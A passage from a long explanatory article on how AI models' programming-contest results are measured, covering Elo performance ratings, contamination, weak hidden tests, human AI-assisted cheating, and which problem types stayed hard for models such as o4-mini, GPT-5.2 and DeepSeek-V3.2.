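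3. Find the rating at which the Elo formula predicts exactly that many people ahead.
4. Repeat for other rounds and average the ratings.

If *k* people finished ahead of the model and their field had ratings R₁, R₂ and so on, step 3 means solving this equation for *r*:

k = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − Rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the chance that person *i* beats a contestant rated *r*. The sum falls as *r* rises, so there is at most one solution, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

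Suppose five people with ratings of 1200, 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000 enter a contest, and an AI system would have come second. One person finished ahead of it, so its performance rating is the rating at which the five people's chances of beating it add up to 1. The chances add up to 1.22 at a rating of 1900 and 0.87 at 2000. At 1961 they are about 1%, 4%, 11%, 28% and 56%, which add up to 1, so the system's performance rating is 1961. If it had come third, the rating would be 1712.

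If the model had come first, no rating would fit its result, because the other contestants' chances of beating it would have to add up to zero, and they are always above zero, however high the model's rating.

*CodeElo*'s printed formula avoids this by using the model's place, rather than the number of people ahead of it, on the left side. In the example, first place then gives a rating of 1961 and second place gives 1712. The two versions agree closely in the middle of a field of thousands, but they can differ by hundreds of points at the top.

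### Tries, time and penalties

Developers also have to decide how closely to follow the contest rules. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company StepFun on its model of the same name, uses a looser procedure than the other two. The table compares these three with AlphaCode's simulation.

| Test | Contests | Tries per problem | Solving time | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 10 large rounds | 10 | Counted | Codeforces |
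| *CodeElo* | 54 rounds, none in Division 1 | 8 | Ignored, but failed tries cost points | Codeforces |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 53 problems from Division 2 rounds | 8 | Ignored | StepFun's own tests |
| *Solvita* | 12 rounds, Division 2 or combined | No fixed number given | Counted | Codeforces |

Models solve more problems when allowed more tries, but most of the gain comes by the fourth. In *CodeElo*'s tests, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini solved 26.9% of the problems with one try, 39.7% with four and 40.0% with eight. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, solved 18.6% with one, 29.4% with four and 32.9% with eight. People can keep submitting as long as the penalties leave them some points, so a limit of eight may slightly understate a model's rating. The Qwen team chose that limit partly to avoid sending Codeforces too many submissions.

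Ignoring solving time has the opposite effect. *CodeElo* assumes that a model submits all its programs in the first minute, because models answer much faster than people. That was reasonable for most of the models it tested in 2024, but it is less so for systems that reason for a long time, such as the OpenAI system that needed about three hours for one problem at the 2026 AtCoder final. StepFun makes the same assumption. It uses its ratings to compare models with one another and warns that they may not be directly comparable with people's.

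The bonus for speed can be large. After OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, asked which problems a model would have to solve to earn that rating. For each of eight recent rounds, raoxj looked up the score of the person whose performance was closest to 2727, then counted how many problems a model would need to solve to reach that score, assuming it solved them in order of difficulty, each in the first minute and on the first try.

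In the three Division 1-only rounds, the model had to solve the problems rated about 1600 to 1700 every time and have a roughly 70% to 80% chance of solving the next problem, rated between 2100 and 2400. It did not have to solve any problem rated near 2700. A person rated 2700 typically solves a problem of that rating late in the contest, when it has lost over 40% of its points, so a model that gets full points on every easier problem can reach the same total without it. Allowing one wrong submission per problem raised the required chances by 10 to 13 percentage points in these rounds, but did not change the hardest problem the model needed in each round.

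A model with a performance rating of 2700 therefore can't necessarily solve half of the problems rated 2700, even though Codeforces defines problem ratings that way for people. Speed was probably not the main reason for o3's rating, since OpenAI later reported that the model had solved most of the problems rated between 2000 and 2999. A list of solved problems with their ratings, such as the one OpenAI published, is better evidence of what a model can do than a single performance rating.

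The standings in *Solvita* have a different problem. Li, Tian and colleagues rank contestants by the number of problems solved and then by penalty, as the ICPC does. Codeforces normally gives harder problems more points, so someone who solves fewer but harder ones can finish ahead. The system's rank may therefore differ from the one it would have had on the real scoreboard.

A model's rating also depends on the programming language it uses. When free to choose, nearly all the models in *CodeElo* wrote Python more than 95% of the time, whereas about 80% of a sample of human submissions were in C++, which runs faster. Every model tested in both languages earned a higher rating in C++. On StepFun's problems, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 solved 81.6% in C++ and 66.5% in Python, even though StepFun doubled the time limit for Python.

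### Which contests, and how many

In *CodeElo*, o1-mini got very different ratings in different divisions, which suggests that ratings don't measure a single fixed skill.

| Rounds | Number of rounds | Who may compete for a rating | o1-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 and 2 combined | 8 | Everyone | 1197 |
| Division 2 | 33 | Up to 2100 | 1541 |
| Division 3 | 10 | Up to 1600 | 1906 |
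| Division 4 | 3 | Up to 1400 | 1792 |
| All | 54 | – | 1578 |

OpenAI's o1-mini would have been rated a Candidate Master on Division 3 contests alone but a Newbie on combined rounds alone. Leaving out Divisions 3 and 4 would lower its average rating to about 1470. The Qwen team notes that models tend to do best in contests that match their level. It left out Division 1 because most models could not solve even the easiest problems there, but doing so would make little sense for the models of 2026.

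Results also vary between rounds of the same kind. For most models in *CodeElo*, the standard deviation of the rating between contests was 300 to 500 points. If a model solves only two or three problems, solving one more can move it ahead of hundreds of contestants. Averaging divides this deviation by the square root of the number of contests, so with 54 contests the uncertainty is about 50 points. With 12 contests, as in OpenAI's and *Solvita*'s tests, it would be 87 to 144 points, and with AlphaCode's ten, 95 to 158. Strong models may be steadier, since their results do not depend on one or two problems.

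This kind of noise can't explain a difference of 500 points, like that between o1-ioi and o3. Smaller differences are less certain. DeepSeek used only ten contests to measure its gains of 153 and 283 points from reinforcement learning. It tested both versions of each model on the same problems, which cancels some of the noise, but the smaller gain could still be partly luck.

A person's rating is noisier than an average over many contests, because each contest moves it roughly halfway to the latest performance. *CodeElo* calculates that such a rating keeps the full variance of a single contest, but the paper's own update rule implies a third of that. If the standard deviation for one contest is 400 points, the rating's standard deviation is still about 230, compared with 54 for an average over 54 contests. A model's averaged rating is therefore steadier than the human ratings beside it on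 a leaderboard.

### When a model solves everything

StepFun decided against *CodeElo*'s method because the best models now do so well in Division 2 that their ratings may be "statistical outliers". Under the method's formula, small changes in rank near the top have a large effect on the rating. If a model competed against 1,000 people all rated 1900, it would get 2698 with ten people ahead of it, 2979 with two ahead, and 3100 with one ahead. Near the top, halving the number of people ahead adds about 120 points, so a few seconds or one careless submission can affect the rating as much as a large difference in skill.

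A model that solves every problem in the first minute would come first whether it competed against 1,000 people or 10,000. If those people were all rated 1900, *CodeElo*'s printed formula would give the model a rating of 3100 in the smaller contest and 3500 in the larger one. The extra 400 points come entirely from the number of entrants. Neither contest has harder problems that could show how much better the model is.

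*Solvita*'s results are hard to interpret for this reason. Li, Tian and colleagues report that three general models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) had ratings of about 2700 to 2850 on their own and at least 3000 inside the harness, after 12 rounds that included Division 2. Their version of the formula has no solution for first place. They describe a computer search over a range such as −500 to 5000, which would return 5000 whenever the system came first. Averaging one rating of 5000 with eleven of 2800 would give 2983. They do not report how often the system came first, so part of the gain they attribute to the harness could come from the search's upper limit.

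Combined and Division 1 rounds raise the ceiling on measurable ratings. Their problems are harder and some contestants are rated above 3000, so the rating formula extrapolates less.

### Problems the model may have seen

If a model was trained after a Codeforces round, its training data may include the published solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in March 2024, collects new problems every month, mainly from AtCoder and the interview-practice site LeetCode. It records when each problem came out, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. If the score drops sharply for problems released after the training data ends, the model had probably memorized some of the earlier solutions.

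Problem dates can show that a model hasn't seen the problems before only if the tester picks problems newer than the model's training data. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a score of 86.4% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. StepFun released the model in 2026, when all of these problems had been public for more than half a year, so the model could have seen them in training, though this isn't proof that it did. The same limitation eventually applies to every fixed set of contests, including *CodeElo*'s, which ran from May to November 2024.

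*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models' results on problems from different years. Its benchmark has 456 problems from informatics olympiads and university contests, 400 from 2024 and 56 from early 2025. All 18 models in its results did worse on the newer problems. The table shows the share of problems that each of five models solved in one try.

| Model | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
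|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 1.3% |

Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would harder problems in 2025. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and was probably trained on few of that year's later contests, yet its score also fell by almost three-quarters. Weaker models tend to lose a larger share of their score when problems get harder, which could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell so much more than o4-mini-high's. With only 56 problems from 2025, a score of 25% is uncertain by about six percentage points. The comparison is a reason to test on new problems, but it doesn't show how much memorization raised the scores on the older problems.

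A claim that contests are newer than a model's training data also needs checking. Li, Tian and colleagues describe *Solvita*'s 12 test rounds, numbered 952 to 963, as the first after the models' training cutoffs. But raoxj was already analysing rounds 975 to 990 in December 2024, so Solvita's rounds almost certainly took place by the end of that year. Models released in 2026 were probably trained on later data. Solvita also keeps a library of solved problems, which its developers filled with 6,325 Codeforces problems, many with official explanations. Unless they removed the 12 test rounds, the system could have looked up related solutions during the test.

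Contamination distorts ratings more than it distorts the percentage of problems solved. A model that has memorized the solution to one very hard problem gets the points for it in the first minute, which can add hundreds of points to a rating based on a single round.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Developers who don't submit to the official judge need their own hidden tests, and these are often too weak, as they were in AlphaCode's dataset.

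Wang and colleagues treat a set of tests as a classifier that can make two kinds of error. It can reject correct programs because some tests are invalid, for example when an input breaks the problem's limits, or accept wrong programs because the tests are incomplete. To measure both, they collected more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem, and counted how many the tests classified correctly.

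The team first had AI agents write programs that generate test inputs and programs that check whether those inputs are valid. People reviewed the checking programs. These tests accepted every correct solution but rejected only 89.9% of the wrong ones. The team then hired 67 competitive programmers, most of them rated above 2000, to write tests aimed at the wrong programs that still passed. A smaller group, each with at least three ICPC gold medals, reviewed the result and wrote more wrong and slow programs to try on it. The finished tests classified every program in the collection correctly. A model can still make a mistake that doesn't appear in the collection, so the true error rate is probably a little above zero.

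If tests accept about 10% of wrong programs, the error matters more when a model has several tries. Suppose a model submits eight wrong programs for a problem, and the tests reject each with a probability of 89.9%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.899^8, or about 57%. In practice the chance would be lower, because the programs often share the same mistake and the tests either catch all of them or none. In a check, StepFun's tests for Division 2 problems accepted every correct submission, but also about 1 in 13 failed ones. StepFun counts a problem as solved if any of eight programs passes, so its ratings are probably somewhat too high.

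Submitting to Codeforces itself avoids the problem, because the site judges each program with the official tests. This is *CodeElo*'s main advantage. However, Wang and colleagues point out that Codeforces forbids automated programs from using its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit. The Qwen team held back its submission software until it had the site's permission. Developers may therefore have to choose between using the best tests and being able to run thousands of programs.

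### Cheating and the human ratings

An AI's rating also depends on the people it is compared with. Since 2024, some of them have been using AI themselves.

Codeforces restricted AI use in September 2024, after the release of o1, The Decoder reported. The site's founder announced the change in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024), writing that neural networks had recently struggled with the simplest contest tasks but were now "reaching new heights". Contestants may still use AI to translate a problem statement word for word or to complete routine code. They may not give a model all or part of the problem to get a solution, or ask it why the judge rejected their program. The rule covers everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants, so it also excludes openly declared AI systems, whose ratings therefore have to come from simulations.

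The rule is hard to enforce. MikeMirzayanov said the site would keep looking for contestants with matching code that was not public before the round. A commenter objected that a model can write a different program for each person who asks. A reply, apparently from the organisers, acknowledged that an online contest cannot strictly enforce all its rules, and that the site had never been able to tell whether someone was working alone or with a large team either.

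AtCoder gradually tightened its rules on AI. In June 2024, its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* stated that AI use had "reduced the reliability of ratings" in its Beginner Contests and banned people from entering problem statements into a model. In November 2024, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* extended the restrictions to the harder Regular Contests but exempted the Grand Contests, the hardest of all, because the organisers planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. In October 2025, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended them to the Grand Contests and banned all generative AI except for translation with a prescribed prompt. By August 2026, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* had also banned conversational AI from short heuristic contests, though contestants could still use approved code completion tools.

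Contestants complain that cheating continues. After Codeforces Global Round 29 in September 2025, SirOcylder (2025) wrote in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* that many otherwise struggling accounts had suddenly solved G, a mathematical problem, pushing down people who had worked it out themselves. According to an update to the post, the site later rolled the ratings back. This is one contestant's suspicion, and a surprising solution does not prove cheating, but the rollback suggests that the organisers also found something wrong with the round.

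Cheating by human contestants can make an AI system look worse than it is. In the earlier example, the system came second among five people and got a rating of 1961. If the person rated 1200 secretly uses AI and finishes first, the system drops to third and its rating falls to 1712, although it solved the same problems. Honest contestants lose points in the same way, so a rating of 1600 may take more skill than it did in 2023.

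If people keep using AI models to cheat in contests, their ratings eventually rise to match the models' level. A new AI system is then partly competing against other AI systems under human names. Percentiles also become less reliable as these accounts fill the higher rating bands. The effect is hard to measure because an undetected cheater looks just like a person who has improved.

Developers therefore have to choose between older and newer rounds. Most human results from before 2024 are genuine, but a recent model has probably been trained on the problems. Newer rounds have fresh problems, but their human results are less reliable. The contests OpenAI used to test o3, held from December 2023 to August 2024, were a good compromise for a model whose training data predates them. No set of online rounds is equally good for a model trained in 2026.

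### What live contests settle

The IOI, the ICPC finals and the AtCoder finals removed several of these doubts because their problems were new, the organisers judged the programs with their own tests, and supervisors watched the human contestants. A model can still benefit from an older problem that resembles a new one, as can a well-trained person.

Luck still affects the results, because each final is a single contest. A system as good as each of 12 finalists would come first about one time in 13. OpenAI's win in AtCoder's algorithmic final is stronger evidence than a first place alone, because its system solved two problems that no finalist did. But the win can't be converted into a rating, because the formula has no solution for first place. The result therefore shows that the system was better than the best people on that day's problems, but not by how much.

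To earn a conventional rating, an AI system would have to enter many live contests under one public account, where its failures would be visible. ALE-Agent has done this in AtCoder's heuristic contests, but Codeforces' rule prevents the same test in its rated rounds.

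## Which problems stayed hard for AI the longest?

In mid-2025, problems rated above 3000 on Codeforces were still too hard for every model tested in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark by researchers and olympiad medallists. Its 584 problems come from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. A world-class contestant can typically solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes, while more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

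Models released at the end of 2025 solved a few hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small NVIDIA model, lists single-attempt scores on two later batches of the benchmark.

| Model | Problems from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | January–April 2025 | 85.4% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January–April 2025 | 94.4% | 70.0% | 5.9% |
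| GPT-5.2 | January–April 2025 | 96.6% | 75.0% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini-high | April–July 2025 | 84.5% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April–July 2025 | 94.8% | 45.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | April–July 2025 | 91.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

The percentages are consistent with hard tiers of only 17 and 13 problems, so GPT-5.2 probably solved one hard problem in the first batch and three in the second. These problems had also been public for months when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out.

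In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported combined single-attempt scores across all three tiers of 83.8% for GLM-5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These combined scores are weak evidence of performance on the hard tier, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 66.4% in the same test although it had solved almost no hard problems in the two batches above.

### Knowledge, logic and observation

The medallists also labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it mostly requires. A knowledge-heavy problem becomes much easier for someone who knows the right theorem or has the right code ready. A logic-heavy problem needs a long, careful derivation. An observation-heavy problem depends on one insight, and the program is short once the solver has found it.

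Their example of an observation-heavy problem is Colouring Game. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and repaints both white. Bob does the same, but at least one of his cells must be blue. Whoever cannot move loses. The program must name the winner for rows of up to 500,000 cells, which rules out trying every sequence of moves.

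Both players should repaint a red-blue pair whenever they can, because this also removes one of the opponent's cells. Alice wins if there are more red cells than blue, and Bob wins if there are more blue. If the numbers are equal, whoever takes the last red-blue pair wins, so only the lengths of the alternating stretches (red, blue, red and so on) matter. A standard theory of games assigns a number to each length. Someone who computes these numbers for short stretches can notice that they repeat every 34 lengths from length 100 on. The finished program is about twenty lines long.

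When the medallists rated the models on each type of problem, o4-mini-high scored above 2400, the grandmaster level, only on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure for quickly answering questions about parts of a list). Most models fell below 1500 on game theory and other types that depend on a key observation. All the models struggled with case work, where a program must handle many special situations. People's ratings varied less across types.

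Reasoning helped more on some types of problems than others. DeepSeek-R1 was rated almost 1,400 points above DeepSeek's V3 model on combinatorics but gained very little on game theory, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on game theory with reasoning than without it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* did not determine whether chains of thought are inherently limited on such problems or would help once models improved enough.

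The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementation. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, partly because people can run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini could not.

Extra attempts helped, especially on problems that a lucky guess can solve. The rating of a version of o4-mini with less reasoning rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, with some of the largest gains in game theory, greedy problems and case work. Even with ten attempts, it solved no problems in the hard tier.

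### Interactive problems

In an interactive problem, the program does not receive all the data at the start and must ask the judge a limited number of questions while it runs. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 of these problems. Its example is a hidden row of zeros and ones in which the program must find, say, the third zero, but can ask only for the sum of a group of consecutive cells.

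If the row has eight cells and the first four add up to 3, those four contain one zero, so the third zero must be in the second half. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so three questions are enough for eight cells and 20 for a million. A program that asks about every cell in turn will exceed the question limit.

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems. Most of o3-mini's programs for these problems sat idle until the judge stopped them. Li and colleagues found the same failure in gpt-oss-120b, where it accounted for 40% of unsuccessful runs. The model seems to have treated interactive problems as ordinary ones and written programs that never queried the judge.

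Stronger models mostly got past this obstacle. Idle programs caused only about 2% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, while 62% were wrong answers, 12% were violations of the rules for communicating with the judge, and 12% came from exceeding the query limit. Exceeding the limit was more common among the stronger models, because a program has to communicate correctly before it can use up its queries.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best single-attempt score on the hardest interactive problems, at 36.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.0%. With five attempts, the scores rose to 59.7% and 49.2%. Experts set the difficulty tiers by judgement and used contest statistics only when available, so these hard problems are not equivalent to those in *LiveCodeBench Pro*.

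Li and colleagues ran a better test of whether interaction itself causes trouble by keeping the problems and revealing the hidden data. Models solved more problems and made fewer communication errors, but wrong answers remained the main cause of failure. The interactive format therefore adds difficulty to problems whose algorithms the models already often get wrong.

### Finding the idea and writing the program

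*Idea First, Code Later* separates finding the idea from writing the code by giving models the idea. Its 83 problems come from regional ICPC contests and exams in a university course, and each comes with an explanation of the solution written by the problem's setter or tester. Nineteen models wrote programs under three conditions: with the problem alone, after writing their own explanation, and with the setter's or tester's explanation.

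| Solved in one attempt | Problem alone | Own explanation | Expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all problems | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all problems | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of 19 models, all problems | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5, hardest third | 37.9% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| Average of 19 models, hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |

With the expert's idea, GPT-5 solved 69 problems instead of 56, so a missing or wrong idea explains about half of its 27 original failures. It still failed the other 14 after being told how to solve them. This does not necessarily contradict the medallists' finding that models are good at implementation, because they compared o3-mini with people of similar skill, who also make coding mistakes.

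The remaining 14 failures probably make GPT-5 look worse at coding than it is. Experts write these explanations for other competitors and leave out steps those readers can fill in. The model also had only one attempt and could not run its program. A system that tests its own code, as o3 learned to do, would catch some of the mistakes.

An IOI medallist examined 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for the 11 problems of one contest. The models seriously misunderstood the task only once. Fifteen explanations described a correct algorithm, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. Of the other seven, five described a wrong algorithm and two described one that was too slow, and none led to an accepted program.

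In one of the slow solutions, DeepSeek-R1 compared two shapes by checking every cell of a grid, although checking their borders would have been enough. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that takes a million checks for each position instead of a few thousand.

Good ideas also helped when they came from another model. Three models wrote code from other models' explanations, and they always did at least as well as they did with their own. Sometimes a weaker model solved more problems with a stronger model's explanations than the stronger model had solved by itself.

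### Failing the third problem and solving the sixth

Yang and colleagues tested their model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, on 40 Codeforces rounds from January to July 2025, with eight attempts per problem. They found it weak on interactive problems, constructive problems and problems that require "hypothesis-driven ideas". They do not define the last category, but Colouring Game would fit because the solver has to guess a rule from small cases.

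A constructive problem asks for an object with certain properties. A simple example is to arrange the numbers from 1 to *n* so that no two neighbours differ by exactly 1. Listing the even numbers and then the odd ones works for every *n* from 4 up. For six numbers, this gives 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. The program is easy to write once someone has thought of this pattern, but there is no standard procedure for finding it.

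Codeforces rounds usually order problems from easier to harder, but the model often failed one problem and solved a later one. In Round 1031 (Division 2), it solved the first two problems and the sixth, but not the third, fourth or fifth. The sixth was worth so many points that the model would still have come 20th out of 11,032 people. Letting it run Python code while reasoning improved its results overall, but in this round it still solved only the same three problems.

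With Python, the model missed a problem and solved a later one in close to half of the 40 rounds. People also do this sometimes, because setters can misjudge which problems will be hard. Some rounds also share problems between divisions, so some failures are counted twice. Even so, missing three problems in a row and then solving the last is unusual for a person.

### ICPC 2025, problem C

None of the 139 university teams at the 2025 ICPC World Finals solved problem C, but Google DeepMind's Gemini solved it within half an hour. The task was to write a program that finds how to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings.

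A simplified case has two ducts, X and Y, and two reservoirs that hold 38 litres each. If all the liquid goes through X, the first reservoir receives 8 litres per minute and the second receives 1. If it all goes through Y, they receive 2 and 5. Filling both reservoirs takes 38 minutes using only X, because the second fills slowly, and 19 minutes using only Y. An even split takes almost 13 minutes. The fastest split sends 30% through X, which gives each reservoir 3.8 litres per minute and fills both in 10 minutes.

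Finding that split takes one line of algebra. But in a large network, changing one duct affects everything downstream, and filling one reservoir faster may slow down another. Lin and Cheng explain that Gemini got around this by giving each reservoir a priority value and maximising the total flow weighted by priority.

If the priorities are 0.7 and 0.3, duct X is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 and Y is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, so all the liquid should go through X. When the priorities are fixed, no duct needs to be partly open. The program can find the most valuable route from each junction by working backward from the reservoirs with dynamic programming, which solves small parts first and reuses their answers.

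The calculation sets an upper limit, even though sending everything through X is not the solution. The slower reservoir cannot receive more than the weighted average of both, so no setting can give it more than 5.9 litres per minute. Other priorities give other limits, and the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, guarantees that some split reaches the lowest of them. In the example, the lowest limit is 3.8 litres per minute, which is exactly the flow from the best split. It occurs at priorities of 0.4 and 0.6, where both ducts give the same weighted average.

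As the priorities change, the limit follows a bowl-shaped curve. The program can find the bottom with ternary search, which compares the limit at two points, discards the part of the range beyond the higher one, and repeats. With three reservoirs, two priorities can vary independently, so the program runs one ternary search inside another.

The solution uses only well-known tools, and the hard part is seeing that a question about ducts can become a question about priorities. That may have suited a model with broad mathematical knowledge. Each student team had 11 other problems to work on and only one computer, so their failure to solve C does not prove that it was the hardest of the twelve.

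The much smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 later solved C too, within 100 submissions, but needed more for problems A and I. It never solved B or G with up to 1,000 generated programs per problem, though the winning team from St. Petersburg had solved both.

More attempts do not always help with the remaining problems. Ficek and colleagues ran their larger model on the same contest with the five-round method they had used for the IOI. It solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems after the first round and 9.6 after the second, but did not improve in the last three rounds.

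### AtCoder 2026, problems D and E

In AtCoder's algorithmic final of July 2026, OpenAI's system took hours to solve problems D and E. In The Decoder's report, Przemysław Dębiak, who won the 2025 heuristic final, explains that AtCoder's on-site problems typically require a lot of thought but are relatively easy to implement, and that these two were unusually hard even by that standard. That makes them the type of problem on which models had done worst in *LiveCodeBench Pro* a year earlier.

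That result suggests that reasoning helps with problems that depend on an insight once the model is strong enough, which *LiveCodeBench Pro* had left as an open question. But the extra computation the system used during the contest may account for part of the improvement.

The finalists found the problems hard in a different order. The best of them solved D but not C, whereas the system had finished C long before D. AtCoder had also expected C to be easier, since it gave C fewer points. Time may partly explain the finalists' order, since a person who spends hours on D has little time left for C.

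### Does AI difficulty follow human difficulty?

On average, models solve fewer problems as the human difficulty rating rises. They also solve fewer in the hardest third of the problems in *Idea First, Code Later*, which ranks them by human teams' success rates. Human difficulty is a much weaker predictor of whether a model will solve an individual problem.

*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易, describes an informal November 2026 test of three models on two problems from a Division 1 round held days earlier. Of the 519 contestants, 58 solved problem D and only the winner solved E2.

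E2 is about a game in which each player has pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player either passes or rams one of their pieces into an opponent's piece. The smaller piece leaves the game, or both do if they are the same size. A player with no pieces left loses, and the program must determine who wins with perfect play. There are far too many positions to try, so the solver needs a rule that gives the winner directly.

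GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program for E2 after 12 and a half minutes, and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both programs first compare the players' largest pieces, then how many of that size each player has. If either comparison shows a difference, the player who is ahead wins, so only the remaining ties need more analysis. The human winner spent 39 minutes on E2 and solved it 109 minutes into the contest, having also solved the other problems.

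On E2, Claude Opus 5.5 returned a command to write a brute-force program and check its guess, but it could not run the command because the testers had switched off its tools. All three models solved D in 7 to 9 minutes. E2 was therefore harder for the models too, but GPT and Gemini took less than twice as long on E2 as on D, whereas 58 times as many people solved D as E2.

The testers checked the two E2 programs against a brute-force solution on small games, with at most four pieces per player, and against each other on six larger games. They never submitted the programs to Codeforces. Since both programs use the same rule, they could share a mistake that appears only in large games.

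Medals are weak evidence of whether people and models find the same problems hard, because gold requires solving about as many problems as the best teams, but not necessarily the same ones. According to *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), Seed 2.0 Pro reached gold-medal level in five ICPC contests from late 2025 while solving only 73% of the problems, with up to eight attempts at each.

Machine-written problems may eventually separate the two kinds of difficulty. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system for rewriting contest problems that leading models almost always solve. On the hard problems, GPT-5.4's single-attempt score fell from 94.8% to 49.7% after rewriting, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. The system was designed to make the problems harder, so the drop does not mean that the models had memorised the originals. Testing human contestants on both versions would show whether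 their scores fall as much.

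## Did general training replace specialised methods?

AlphaCode and o1-ioi were specialised systems, with training and harnesses built for contests. OpenAI's researchers have argued since early 2025 that scaling up general reinforcement learning works better. Their first evidence was that o3, with a very simple selection rule, far outscored o1-ioi on the 2024 olympiad problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has stressed at each later contest that it did not train its systems specifically for the event. The system that won AtCoder's algorithmic final in July 2026 used only what an OpenAI researcher called a small harness.

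"General" can mean that developers did not train the model specifically for contests, that the harness has no contest-specific parts, or that the same model is also good at other work. A system can be general in one of these senses but not another. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, for example, won a live heuristic contest by using other companies' general models in a harness built for such contests.

OpenAI has published too little about its contest systems to show what each part contributed. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are easier to study. Several have reached gold-medal scores on past olympiad problems, and their developers describe the training and the harness in detail.

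### Contest problems in general training

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the best open examples of a general model succeeding at contests. It scored 492 out of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, enough for tenth place, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It also solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, with 14 submissions, and reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek calls it a general-purpose model and says it achieved the programming results "without targeted training".

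However, its training included a lot of programming. To build the V3.2 family, DeepSeek first made specialised models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and general logical reasoning. It trained each one with extensive reinforcement learning, then used them to generate training examples for the general model. Training on these examples brought the general model almost to the specialists' level in each area, and further reinforcement learning eliminated the remaining difference. For Speciale, DeepSeek used only reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers.

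"Without targeted training" therefore seems to mean that DeepSeek did not prepare the model for these two events. OpenAI had prepared o1-ioi for the olympiad by having it practise the submission format.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs hard problems that software can check. Contest problems come with tests, so developers have a good reason to include them in general training. DeepSeek had already used thousands of them for R1. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small NVIDIA model meant for chat, mathematics, software work and other tasks, Yang and colleagues collected about 165,000 programming problems, originally from Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites. That is about twelve times as many as the 13,328 used to train AlphaCode, which DeepMind built only for contests.

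OpenAI has not said which problems its general models train on. If they resemble the problems DeepSeek and NVIDIA use, general training included contest problems rather than replacing training on them. Developers of strong models could, however, drop preparation for a particular event. A direct test of whether general training can replace training on contest problems would be to remove all such problems from a leading model's training data and then enter it in a contest, but none of these developers has published such a test.

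### GenCluster: a general model in a contest harness

In October 2025 Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA reported the first gold-medal score on an IOI problem set by an open-weight model. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, and did not train it any further. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, around the time the olympiad ended, so it is unlikely to have trained on the problems. The harness, GenCluster, has four steps:

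1. Split the six problems into their 39 subtasks and have the model write 5,000 programs for each. Discard those that do not compile.
2. Run every program on 100 generated test inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
3. Hold a tournament. Each cluster enters the program with the longest chain of thought and plays ten matches against randomly chosen clusters. In each match the model reads both programs and picks the one it thinks is better. The clusters are then ranked by wins.
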